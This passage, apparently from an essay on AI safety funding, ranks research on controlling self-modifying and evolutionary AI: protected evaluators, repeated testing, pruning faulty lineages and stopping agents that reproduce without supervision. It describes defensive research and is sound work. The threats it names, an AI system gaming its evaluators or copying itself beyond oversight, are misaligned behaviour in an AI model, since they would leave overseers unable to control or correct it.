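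This argument is convincing about how to divide the whole budget, but less convincing about how to spend the next dollar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (August 2026) announced an $875,000 grant for work on governing and controlling self-modifying AI, while the start-up Recursive launched with $650 million. One grant doesn't show how much funding the whole field receives, but a small team could test several of these safeguards on existing open-source systems without training a model.

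Protected evaluators and repeated testing are the best work to do first, because they would make RL and ordinary agents safer even if evolutionary methods turned out to be marginal. Research on removing faulty lineages can stay small unless developers begin to rely on long searches with archives. Work on agents that reproduce without supervision is the lowest priority for current budgets, but a developer should do this work before running a population of such agents, because stopping the copying afterwards could be much harder.
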